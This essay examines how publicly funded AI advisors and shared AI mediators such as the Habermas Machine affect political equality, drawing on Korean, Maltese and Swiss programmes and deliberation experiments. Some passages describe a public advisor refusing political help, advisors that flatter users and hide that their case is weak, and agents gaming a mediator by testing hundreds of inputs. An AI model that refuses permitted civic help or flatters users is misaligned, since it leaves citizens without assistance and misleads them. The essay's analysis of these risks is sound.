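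Officials interviewed in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026) said the companies must provide the chatbot's essential functions without charges or usage limits, but may add advertisements or paid features to specialised services. At least half of the model use must be domestic, and at least 30 per cent must come from domestic models that other companies developed. Foreign models are allowed only for tasks that domestic ones can't yet do well, such as the hardest reasoning. The services must also include a public-service agent meant to find benefits a user qualifies for, check the requirements and apply on her behalf.

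Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on 1 December that the service had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign AI, as 송 (2026) reported in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. An average like this could conceal a large gap on hard tasks. If the service were equal to paid foreign AI at drafting letters but half as good at long research, it would serve the tenant well until she met an opponent who could do long research. Bae also said that the service might not be complete until the end of 2027.

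### Public models with other people's tools

Switzerland's public institutions have built a language model but left it to others to build advisors with it. The two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published its weights, code and details of its training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Anyone can adapt the model. For example, a legal aid office could connect it to local housing law and the court's forms, and run it on its own computers so that no company sees tenants' questions.

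The model would account for little of the cost of such a service. If 10,000 tenants a year each used 200,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model would cost $2,000 a year. Employing two people to keep the legal information current and answer the telephone would cost far more.

Apertus is weaker than the best open-weight models, and much weaker than the best commercial ones. Its largest 2025 version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as A.X K2, the main model in SK Telecom's service. The legal aid office could build on a stronger open-weight model such as the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, but then it could not check what the model had learned from. This matters because Hall and Miyazaki traced the slant in Japanese voting advice to the websites that the models could read. With Apertus, researchers can look for such an imbalance in the training data.

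The table compares all the designs, including Altman's.

| Design | Who builds the model | Who pays | Who controls the advisor | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Floor (US) | Any certified company | Government, through a levy on AI companies or the Universal Service Fund | The company the user picks, within the certification rules | Proposal |
| Bought subscription (Malta) | OpenAI or Microsoft | Government, on undisclosed terms | The company | About 32,000 people have qualified |
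| National service (South Korea) | Mostly domestic companies | Government and the companies | The companies, within ministry rules | Launch due on 15 December |
| Public open model (Switzerland) | Public universities and a national computing centre | Public research funds, then whoever runs each tool | Whoever runs the tool | Model free to download |
| Universal basic compute | An AI company | Unsettled | The company, with users free to sell or donate their share | Idea |

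### The gap above the floor

A floor may be all that a threshold standard of equality requires, but someone who holds a gap standard will object that the homeowner can still buy more. In the earlier model of influence, the homeowner with premium AI had a strength of 9 against the tenant's 3, which gave him 75 per cent of the influence. If a public advisor raised the tenant's strength to 5, his share would fall to 64 per cent. He would get the public advisor too, and could spend the $20 a month he saved on more agents. To recover his old share, however, he would need a strength of 15, three times hers, and an extra $20 is unlikely to buy that.

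Giving every resident a basic AI advisor reduces inequality between residents more than it reduces inequality between residents and organisations, such as property developers, that can afford better ones. Pooled allowances, or free tools for tenants' associations, may therefore matter more than a better account for each tenant.

A government can also narrow the gap through the way it pays for the floor. If the developer spent $10,000 a month on agents, a 10 per cent levy on that spending would raise $1,000, enough for fifty monthly subscriptions at $20. The levy would also make it easier for the remaining inequality to meet Estlund's condition. A levy on AI companies' revenue would be less well targeted, because the companies could recover it by raising prices for everyone, including the tenants' federation.

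Instead of providing AI advisors, a government could try to limit the ones available to the best-equipped citizens. Such a limit would be hard to enforce when anyone can download an open-weight model, and it would stop people from finding good arguments as well as from using them to win debates.

### Who takes up the offer

A free advisor could even widen inequality if the people who already do well are the ones who use it. The Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues makes it possible to estimate when. If a share *p* of the less educated and a share *q* of the more educated use the advisor, and nobody else has AI, the average gap in standard deviations becomes

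0.548 + 0.834q − 1.242p.

Here 0.548 is the gap without AI, and 0.834 and 1.242 are the gains of the more and the less educated people who use it. The gap grows when 0.834q is larger than 1.242p, or when q is more than about 1.5 times p. If 3 per cent of less educated people and 9 per cent of more educated people earned a subscription, the gap would rise slightly, from 0.548 to 0.586. If 90 per cent of each group had one, it would shrink to 0.18.

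These figures are based on one writing task and on the assumption that people who sign up gain as much as the average participant. But a ratio of 1.5 is not unusual: in Pew's survey, upper-income Americans were 1.6 times as likely as lower-income ones to use chatbots at all.

Malta's course could narrow or widen the gap between citizens. It may help people write better prompts, since less educated people in Argentina wrote less detailed ones, and notice when a chatbot is wrong. But requiring the course for access favours people who have time to study and are comfortable with online assessments. The published uptake figures aren't broken down by income or schooling, so nobody can tell which effect is larger. Giving people the subscription first and offering the course afterwards would keep most of the benefit. The government could test this by giving some randomly chosen applicants immediate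 access.

South Korea's ministry put more weight on reaching people. 김 (2026), in *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*, reports that half the selection points went to access and plans for attracting users, compared with 30 points for quality, reliability and security. The winners all plan to offer AI through services people already use. SK Telecom's group will let people who struggle with apps use its agent by telephone and text message. Kakao will put its service inside KakaoTalk and wants 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*. The 2027 target is only about a fifth of the population.

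A proposal from President Lee Jae Myung could work against this effort. At the cabinet meeting on 1 December, he suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service more, arguing that their use improves it. This would pay the most to people who already find AI useful and nothing to people the service has not reached. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that the government is considering the dividend along with vouchers, to attract users and encourage competition between the companies. Vouchers would bring the Korean design closer to the Token Floor.

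Public libraries have long dealt with unequal access to information. They require no income test or course, and librarians help people who do not know what to ask for. A free account alone does nothing for people who see no use for a chatbot. A librarian who went through a zoning notice with a retired resident might help more.

### Whether free chatbots are already enough

Commercial chatbots already provide a minimum level of help. If the tenant can get a decent explanation and draft for free, spending $240 a year on her may add little to her influence. That money would also pay for several hours of a community organiser's time.

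The Korean government's case for its service rests partly on the limits of free plans. About 23 million Koreans used generative AI in 2025, and 21 million of them relied on free versions of foreign services, according to ministry figures that 김 cites. Officials worried that daily limits on those versions would leave their users behind people who paid. That argument weakened when OpenAI removed its limit on text chat, although upload limits and differences between free and paid models remain. Bae accepts that another free chatbot would add nothing, and said AI for All's advantage must be that it is comparable to paid services. In September he warned that it would fail unless it differed clearly from foreign AI (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*).

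The stronger argument for public provision is that companies have little reason to offer some things that citizens need. A general chatbot may not know that the county court changed its eviction form last month, and it can't issue an official certificate. The Korean services can issue certificates because the government has connected them to its own systems. SK Telecom's group plans to offer 83 kinds. Equivalent services for political participation would alert citizens when a council publishes an agenda, search its old minutes, and submit comments in the right format. These would also be useful to people who already have a good commercial advisor.

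A company can withdraw its free plan or fill it with advertisements, so citizens who rely on it have no guaranteed minimum level of service. A government could protect them at low cost by keeping an open model ready to run, without competing with ChatGPT for users while ChatGPT serves them well.

### Dependence on one company

Public money can also strengthen a company that citizens may later want to leave. The Next Web describes the attraction for OpenAI, which reaches people who would never have bought a subscription and may pay for one after the free year. If a third of the 32,000 Maltese who have qualified paid $20 a month, they would spend about $2.6 million a year. Their saved conversations and habits would also make switching harder. Participants can choose a Microsoft subscription instead, but this reduces the dependence only a little because there are just two options and Microsoft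 is a long-standing investor in OpenAI.

Frazier responds that people must be able to spend their tokens with any certified company. This would help if small non-profits could afford certification. If the process took a year and a team of lawyers, only the largest companies would qualify, and the Token Floor would protect them from competition. A right to transfer saved conversations would also make it easier to switch advisors.

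South Korea sets quotas for domestic models to strengthen its own companies. The rule that 30 per cent must come from other developers prevents each group from promoting only its own model, but Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own AI models, did not apply, reportedly in part because of that rule. An official also said that the government might replace services with very few users after a yearly review. That would keep the public from paying indefinitely for a bad service only if people stop using advisors that serve them badly, and most participants in Project Deal who had the weaker agent did not notice any disadvantage.

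### Whose agent is it?

People who rely on an AI advisor need to know that it is *loyal*, meaning that it pursues their goals, within the law, even where its maker or funder would prefer something else. Lazar and Cuéllar expect that, on present trends, most people will use agents that belong to the large digital platforms. A social media company can now influence people only on its own site, but a company whose agent handles everything its users do online could monitor and steer all of it. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that an agent for every citizen "truly and exclusively focused on defending her interests" would be a counterweight.

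- A *cognitive prosthetic* helps her act on her goals, or work out what they are. It might ask the tenant whether she wants to stay in the neighbourhood or get the best price for leaving.
- A *shield* protects her from surveillance and manipulation. It might warn her that the developer's letter plays on her fear of losing her deposit.
- An *advocate* asserts her rights and represents her in decisions that affect her. It might object that the council published its notice two days late.

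Every design gives somebody a reason to fall short of this ideal. OpenAI wants Maltese users to renew. The Korean companies may sell advertisements around specialised services and will hold their users' data, while the government monitors how they handle it. Officials also intend to judge those services more by their perceived performance and number of users than by technical tests. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts that an AI that aims to please will flatter its users. A company that will lose its funding if its users leave has a strong reason to build such an AI, and may be slow to tell the tenant that her case is weak. An independent test of how often each service corrects its users would be a useful addition to the yearly review.

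The harder case is when the user's opponent is the government itself. If the housing department refuses the tenant's application for rent support, the Korean-style public-service agent that filed it should also draft her appeal if she asks. Governments already fund advice against themselves through legal aid. American states pay public defenders to oppose their own prosecutors, and the Supreme Court held in *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981) that a public defender representing a client does not act on the state's behalf. In 1996 Congress barred lawyers with federal legal aid money from helping clients challenge welfare laws, but the Court struck down that restriction by five votes to four in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), partly because it would distort lawyers' normal role.

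Those lawyers are loyal because they owe professional duties to their clients, and a court or bar association can punish them for breaking those duties. A chatbot can't be disciplined this way, but a legislature could place a similar duty on the company that runs a publicly funded advisor. It could ban third-party payments that influence the advice, require the company to publish any instructions it received from officials, and let users sue. Legal aid also shows the risk of underfunding, since it leaves poor Americans without enough help for most of their serious legal problems. Even a loyal advisor guarantees citizens little if the government can cut its funding. AI may be less vulnerable to this, because an additional conversation costs far less than an additional hour with a lawyer.

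A loyal agent is of little use if other organisations refuse to deal with it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes three principles to prevent this. A user entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means that work. The first principle matters most to the tenant. If she can report repairs only through her landlord's website, and the site blocks agents, her publicly funded advisor can't file reports or keep a record of them for her. American law on this is unsettled, but a preliminary ruling in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity suggests that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

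The disclosure principle could sometimes hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the tenant's agent must reveal whom it acts for when searching her landlord's listings for a cheaper flat, the landlord will learn that she is thinking of leaving.

### Political questions

A public advisor is most likely to disappoint its users on politics. Some governments demand propaganda from AI services. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A democratic government can exert pressure more quietly through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Token Floor would give whoever writes the certification rules similar power over the whole population's advisors. Writing those rules would raise the political egalitarian's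 dilemma that Peter describes.

Avoiding political questions may be a more common fault. Any political answer from a publicly funded advisor could become a scandal for the minister responsible, while a refusal is unlikely to. But refusals affect citizens unequally. If the public advisor won't help the tenant write to her councillor, the homeowner will still have his private one, and people who rely on the public advisor will lose help with the activity for which political equality matters most.

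Neutrality within an answer is easy to confuse with neutrality between users. A voter who asks whether the tower would lower rents wants the evidence on both sides, so a balanced answer suits her. It doesn't suit a tenant who asks for the best case against the tower, because she wants an advocate. The public should be able to demand neutrality between users, so that a resident who wants the tower gets help of the same quality as the tenant does. This duty is closer to a legal aid office's than to a broadcaster's.

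Researchers can measure neutrality between users by sending an advisor pairs of opposite requests. They could ask for a hundred letters that criticise the housing minister and a hundred that praise her, then compare how often the advisor refuses, how long the letters are and how many checkable facts they contain. An independent body should run the test and publish the results, because the minister has an interest in the advisor being worse at criticising her.

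Public libraries offer another model of neutrality. They hold books that attack the government that funds them, let readers choose what to read, and in most American states must by law keep borrowing records confidential. A public advisor should be at least as confidential, because the tenant's questions about her lease and debts, and her opinion of the mayor, reveal more than a list of books. Under the Korean arrangement, the companies may use conversations to improve their services if users consent or if the companies first remove identifying details, but the tenant's description of her eviction may identify her even without her name.

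American courts have given libraries less protection from their funders than they have given legal aid lawyers. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to require internet filters in libraries that accept certain federal funds, though adults can ask staff to turn them off. The leading opinion distinguished libraries from legal aid lawyers, whose job is to argue against the government. An AI advisor acts like a library when a tenant asks what the zoning code says, and like a lawyer when she asks it to argue that the council broke the code. If courts treated it only as a library, Congress could attach more conditions to its funding, so legislators who want advisors to be loyal to their users would do better to write that duty into law at the start.

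### What an advisor cannot do for a citizen

Lazar and Cuéllar accept that citizens already delegate work to representatives and lawyers, and see no decisive reason why AI agents shouldn't do some of it. But they think some parts of democracy lose their value when people delegate them. People change their views by meeting those they disagree with, and citizens have reasons to take part themselves that an agent can't satisfy. If a government relied on agents to speak for people who would otherwise be left out, it would get what Lazar and Cuéllar call "merely an ersatz substitute" for inclusion. They also want procedures for final decisions to be simple enough that the losers can see how they lost.

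This limits what a council can claim to have achieved by giving every tenant an advisor. An agent could file sixty well-argued objections from the block while all sixty tenants were at work. The council would have the tenants' arguments, but no councillor would have met a tenant. Councillors could not ask the retired neighbour how he gets to his dialysis clinic, and the tenants could not hear the developer's answer and decide whether it satisfied them. Holding the hearing on a Saturday, when more tenants could attend, would address this better than a more capable model.

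## Sharing one AI system among all participants

With separate advisors, the tenant and the homeowner remain opponents with unequally capable advisors. A forum could instead use one AI system for everybody. Suppose the council asks fifty randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends writing a policy on towers that replace occupied flats. An *AI mediator*, a system that serves the whole group and takes no side, could help them find a text that most accept. Another shared system could answer their questions about rents and planning law. How much either system would increase equality depends partly on how equal such forums already are.

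### Forums without AI

Organisers of deliberative forums try to cancel out the advantages participants bring. In a Deliberative Poll, James Fishkin's format, they select participants at random, pay them and cover their travel. Everyone gets the same balanced briefing, discusses it in a randomly assigned, moderated group, and can question a panel of experts. Participants record their opinions privately before and after, and organisers don't ask the groups to agree. Selection is never quite random in practice, and men, young people and those with less education are especially likely to be missing.

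Data from 21 of these polls, covering 5,736 people in 372 small groups, give little support to the fear that privileged members dominate. The analysts, who included organisers of the polls, checked whether each group's average opinion moved towards the starting position of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members. For each of the three, this happened in slightly fewer than half the cases. The average shift was at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to three people in a group of twenty each moving by 0.1. Individuals changed their opinions by about 0.2 on average, but not systematically towards those of the privileged.

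Groups without a moderator can be much less equal. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five and asked each group to choose a rule for sharing money its members would later earn. They randomly varied the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously, then measured each person's share of the talking time, which would be 20 per cent if everyone spoke equally.

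| Women in the group of five | Majority rule: average woman / average man | Unanimity: average woman / average man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% / 22% | 18% / 21% |
| 2 | 17% / 22% | 18% / 22% |
| 3 | 16% / 26% | 17% / 24% |
| 4 | 20% / 18% | 18% / 29% |

Under majority rule, women needed four of the five seats to reach equality. Requiring unanimity helped a lone woman, probably because the group could not decide without her, but it also helped a lone man, who took 29 per cent of the talking time. Members tended to name those who talked more as the most influential. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and the majority decided, women faced more negative than positive interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. *Speaking while female and at a disadvantage* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports a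 similar pattern on school boards in 20 US states, where women rarely spoke in proportion to their numbers until they held most of the seats.

The polls and the experiments measured different things, since a group may still end up near a quiet member's opinion. Their designs also differed. The polls had moderators and required no joint decision, while the fifty residents must agree on a text. A lone tenant at a table of homeowners might be in much the same position as the lone woman in the experiments, although those tested gender and not housing.

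### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator could remove the contest for speaking time by having people write instead. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a round takes about fifteen minutes.

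1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and passes on the drafts that do best.
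5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the software returns the winner to them.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, the members rank those too, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to one another. The outcome depends largely on a simulated election that compares drafts in pairs. For example, five residents might have to choose among approving the tower, approving it only if the developer rehouses the tenants nearby, and refusing it. Two residents prefer them in that order, two prefer the reverse order, and the fifth puts the rehousing condition first. Only one resident ranks conditional approval first, but it wins because it beats each of the other options three to two. If three of the five had put plain approval first, it would have beaten both alternatives, and the other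 two residents would have had to rely on the round of criticism.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain and a model that is now several generations old. In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member as a mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the model's. Members preferred the model's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and did not receive a round of criticism. Outside judges found the model's statements clearer, but detected no difference in how well the two sets included the minority's view.

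Groups also disagreed less after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion in complete agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change in comparison groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

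People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. Members still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in roughly 30 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further, so the researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shift.

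These weights concern minority *opinions*, so they do not show whether less educated members affected the text as much as others did. The average paragraph was 65 words long. A tenant who wrote "I am against it, it isn't fair on us" would add to the minority's weight, but she would give the machine no reason to include. The format addresses Sanders's and Young's complaint about confident speakers better than their complaint about fluent ones.

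The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, class and other characteristics. Agreement increased again. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and no policy depended on it.

### Equality inside the mediator

Tessler and colleagues (2026) argue that the election step lets designers build in fairness explicitly, because they can choose and publish the rule for combining preferences. They also suggest that AI could coach people before the group meets, asking questions that help them work out what they think and say it clearly. This could help the tenant with the vague paragraph, but Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching that builds rapport also creates opportunities for manipulation.

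Spang and Coeckelbergh argue in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* that equal ballots can be unfair when some people have more to lose. The tenant may lose her home, while the homeowner may gain a closer supermarket. The forum could collect scores instead of rankings to let people express how much they care. Suppose four homeowners each give statement A a 9 and statement B a 7, while the tenant gives A a 1 and B a 6. Adding up the scores selects A, by 37 to 34. A rule based only on the least satisfied member's score selects B, because its lowest score is 6 and A's is 1. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine was tested with both kinds of rule.

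However, participants can gain by exaggerating their scores. Under the rule that protects the least satisfied member, one homeowner could make A win by giving B a score of 0. Rankings limit this kind of exaggeration, but they don't record how much more losing a home matters than a longer walk to the shops.

Equality also depends on how well the second model predicts each person's preferences. Language models may do this less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would in effect misrecord their votes. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

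The experiments tested groups of at most five. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest a hundred tables of ten, then ten clusters of ten tables, then a final round, with a common statement at each stage. Participants could inspect each stage, whereas a single summary of a thousand opinions would be difficult to check. But a small group's concerns could be lost. If sixty of the thousand residents live in the tenant's block and are assigned to tables at random, more than half the tables will have none of them. If a table's statement mentions relocation only when at least three members raise it, about two tables in a hundred would mention it. If the clusters applied a similar rule, the issue would almost certainly be dropped at the next stage. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that summaries by language models already tend to under-represent minority views.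 Organisers could look for points that many people across the tables raised but no statement included.

### One AI expert for the whole assembly

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) proposes using a shared system for a different job, replacing the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Good experts are scarce and expensive. They often struggle to explain their subject to outsiders, and career concerns or interest groups may influence their advice. A language model can answer every member at once, rephrase an answer as often as someone asks, and draw on several fields. The tenant could ask five times what "viability" means without a homeowner who already knows listening in. The system would give everyone in the room the same help, unlike a publicly provided advisor used at home.

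Špecián expects AI advisors to invent facts less often in future. He worries more about values, because an advisor has to decide what to put first and how to frame it, and so could impose its priorities on an assembly. He thinks discussion and voting protect against faulty advice from machines as well as from people. He also suggests specially training the models, teaching members how to ask them questions, and using several AI advisors that argue with one another.

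Majority voting corrects fewer mistakes when everyone relies on the same advisor. If fifty-one members judged a yes-or-no question independently and each was right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 93 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes would tend to cancel out. If they all deferred to an advisor that was right 80 per cent of the time, each member would be right more often, but the majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time. The most important of Špecián's safeguards is therefore the use of advisors that argue with one another, provided that they do not all come from the same model and make the same errors.

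### Who stays away

Even a fair system does not help people who decline to take part because it uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each read about six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. Respondents were willing to take part 47.4 per cent of the time when a person would do the task and 40.0 per cent when AI would. Expectations of the discussion's quality fell by a similar amount. Among respondents who at least once had no interest in a session run with AI, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as the reason, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people.

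The loss was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in AI, used it more or attributed human qualities to it. Income and education did not significantly affect willingness to take part, so the new gap does not simply follow existing divides in income and education. But the invitation was hypothetical, and money and free time may matter more when people have to turn up.

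Sharing one AI system could make a randomly selected forum less representative if people who distrust AI are less likely to take part. Suppose that half of a city's residents distrust AI, and that 30 per cent of them and 50 per cent of everyone else accept an invitation. People who distrust AI would then hold 37.5 per cent of the seats instead of half. Organisers could reserve seats by attitude to AI, as they often do for age and region, but the distrustful people who accepted might still differ from those who refused.

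People who have used such systems seem to like them better. Participants on a Stanford platform rated AI-moderated discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones, and most people in the 2024 experiments felt that they had influenced the result, but all of them had already agreed to take part. The German respondents minded AI much less as a fact-checker than as a summariser, which suggests using it to check facts and leaving summaries to people. Tessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a human moderator edits the AI's drafts. Residents who write privately to an AI may agree on a text without learning to trust one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation, and involving a human moderator would partly address this.

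### Private advisors inside the forum

The homeowner can still prepare with his own AI at home. The forum limits what he gains, because each person submits one short paragraph and one ranking, no matter how many agents they use. The quality of his arguments could still matter in discussion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to participants taking up well-reasoned arguments, and his advisor may find him more such arguments than hers does.

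The homeowner could also try to manipulate the mediator. Tessler and colleagues warn that participants may misreport their opinions strategically and get better at this with practice. If the forum published its software for people to check, his AI agents could do the practising for him. They could run a copy overnight, guess what the others would write, test five hundred versions of his paragraph and pick the one that moved the group's statement closest to his view. The forum could collect phones and have everyone write in the room, but this would exclude people who rely on a phone to translate or read aloud, unless the forum supplied those tools.

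### Whoever sets up the system

Organisers have always influenced forums by choosing the question and the briefing. With an AI mediator, they also choose the model, its training data and the rule for combining preferences. In the example with scores, the same five residents would get statement A under one rule and statement B under the other. An official who wanted the tower could choose the first rule and still truthfully tell everyone that the system counted them equally.

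Participants may not notice choices of this kind. Joshua Cohen, who helped to formulate the deliberative ideal, and Henrik Kugelberg wrote a letter to *Science* about the 2024 experiments. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025), they argued that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. Participants do rank the final drafts themselves, which limits the designer's influence. But they can choose only from the drafts they see, and the 2024 system did nothing to make those drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

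The residents could vote on the rule before they saw any statements, and the tenants' federation and the developer could each appoint someone to inspect the system. Control of the model itself is harder to share. In 2024, DeepMind's small model, trained on thousands of people's rankings, did better at the task than a larger general model that had only received instructions. If that is still true, a city would have to collect such data or depend on a company that had collected it.

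### Outside the forum

Most citizens will never take part in such a forum. Enríquez and colleagues put the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. If a city of 100,000 adults held one fifty-person assembly a year, a resident would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in fifty years, so a tenant would probably not be a member even of an assembly that discussed her own block.

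Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can extend deliberation to many more people by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping discussions civil. The computing for each extra participant costs little, and that cost has been falling about tenfold a year. But deliberating still takes participants' time. If all 100,000 adults spent one hour on the tower, that would add up to about fifty working years, and people with two jobs would find the hour hardest to spare.

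A shared system also does not change who owns the most capable models, who can afford to run thirty agents, or how online platforms make money. Enríquez and colleagues blame part of the poor quality of online debate on advertising, which rewards platforms for divisive posts that keep people scrolling. They call on machine-learning researchers to judge systems by the quality of the discussion instead of by engagement, but a company that makes its money from attention has little financial reason to use a system that does well by that measure.

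This criticism is strongest when the forum only advises. Once the fifty residents had recommended rehousing within a mile, the developer's agents could return to writing briefings and comments for officials, and the council could quietly adopt something weaker. The council could make this harder by promising in advance to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The developer would then have to argue openly against recommendations that randomly chosen residents had written, and any citizen could check the council's reasons.
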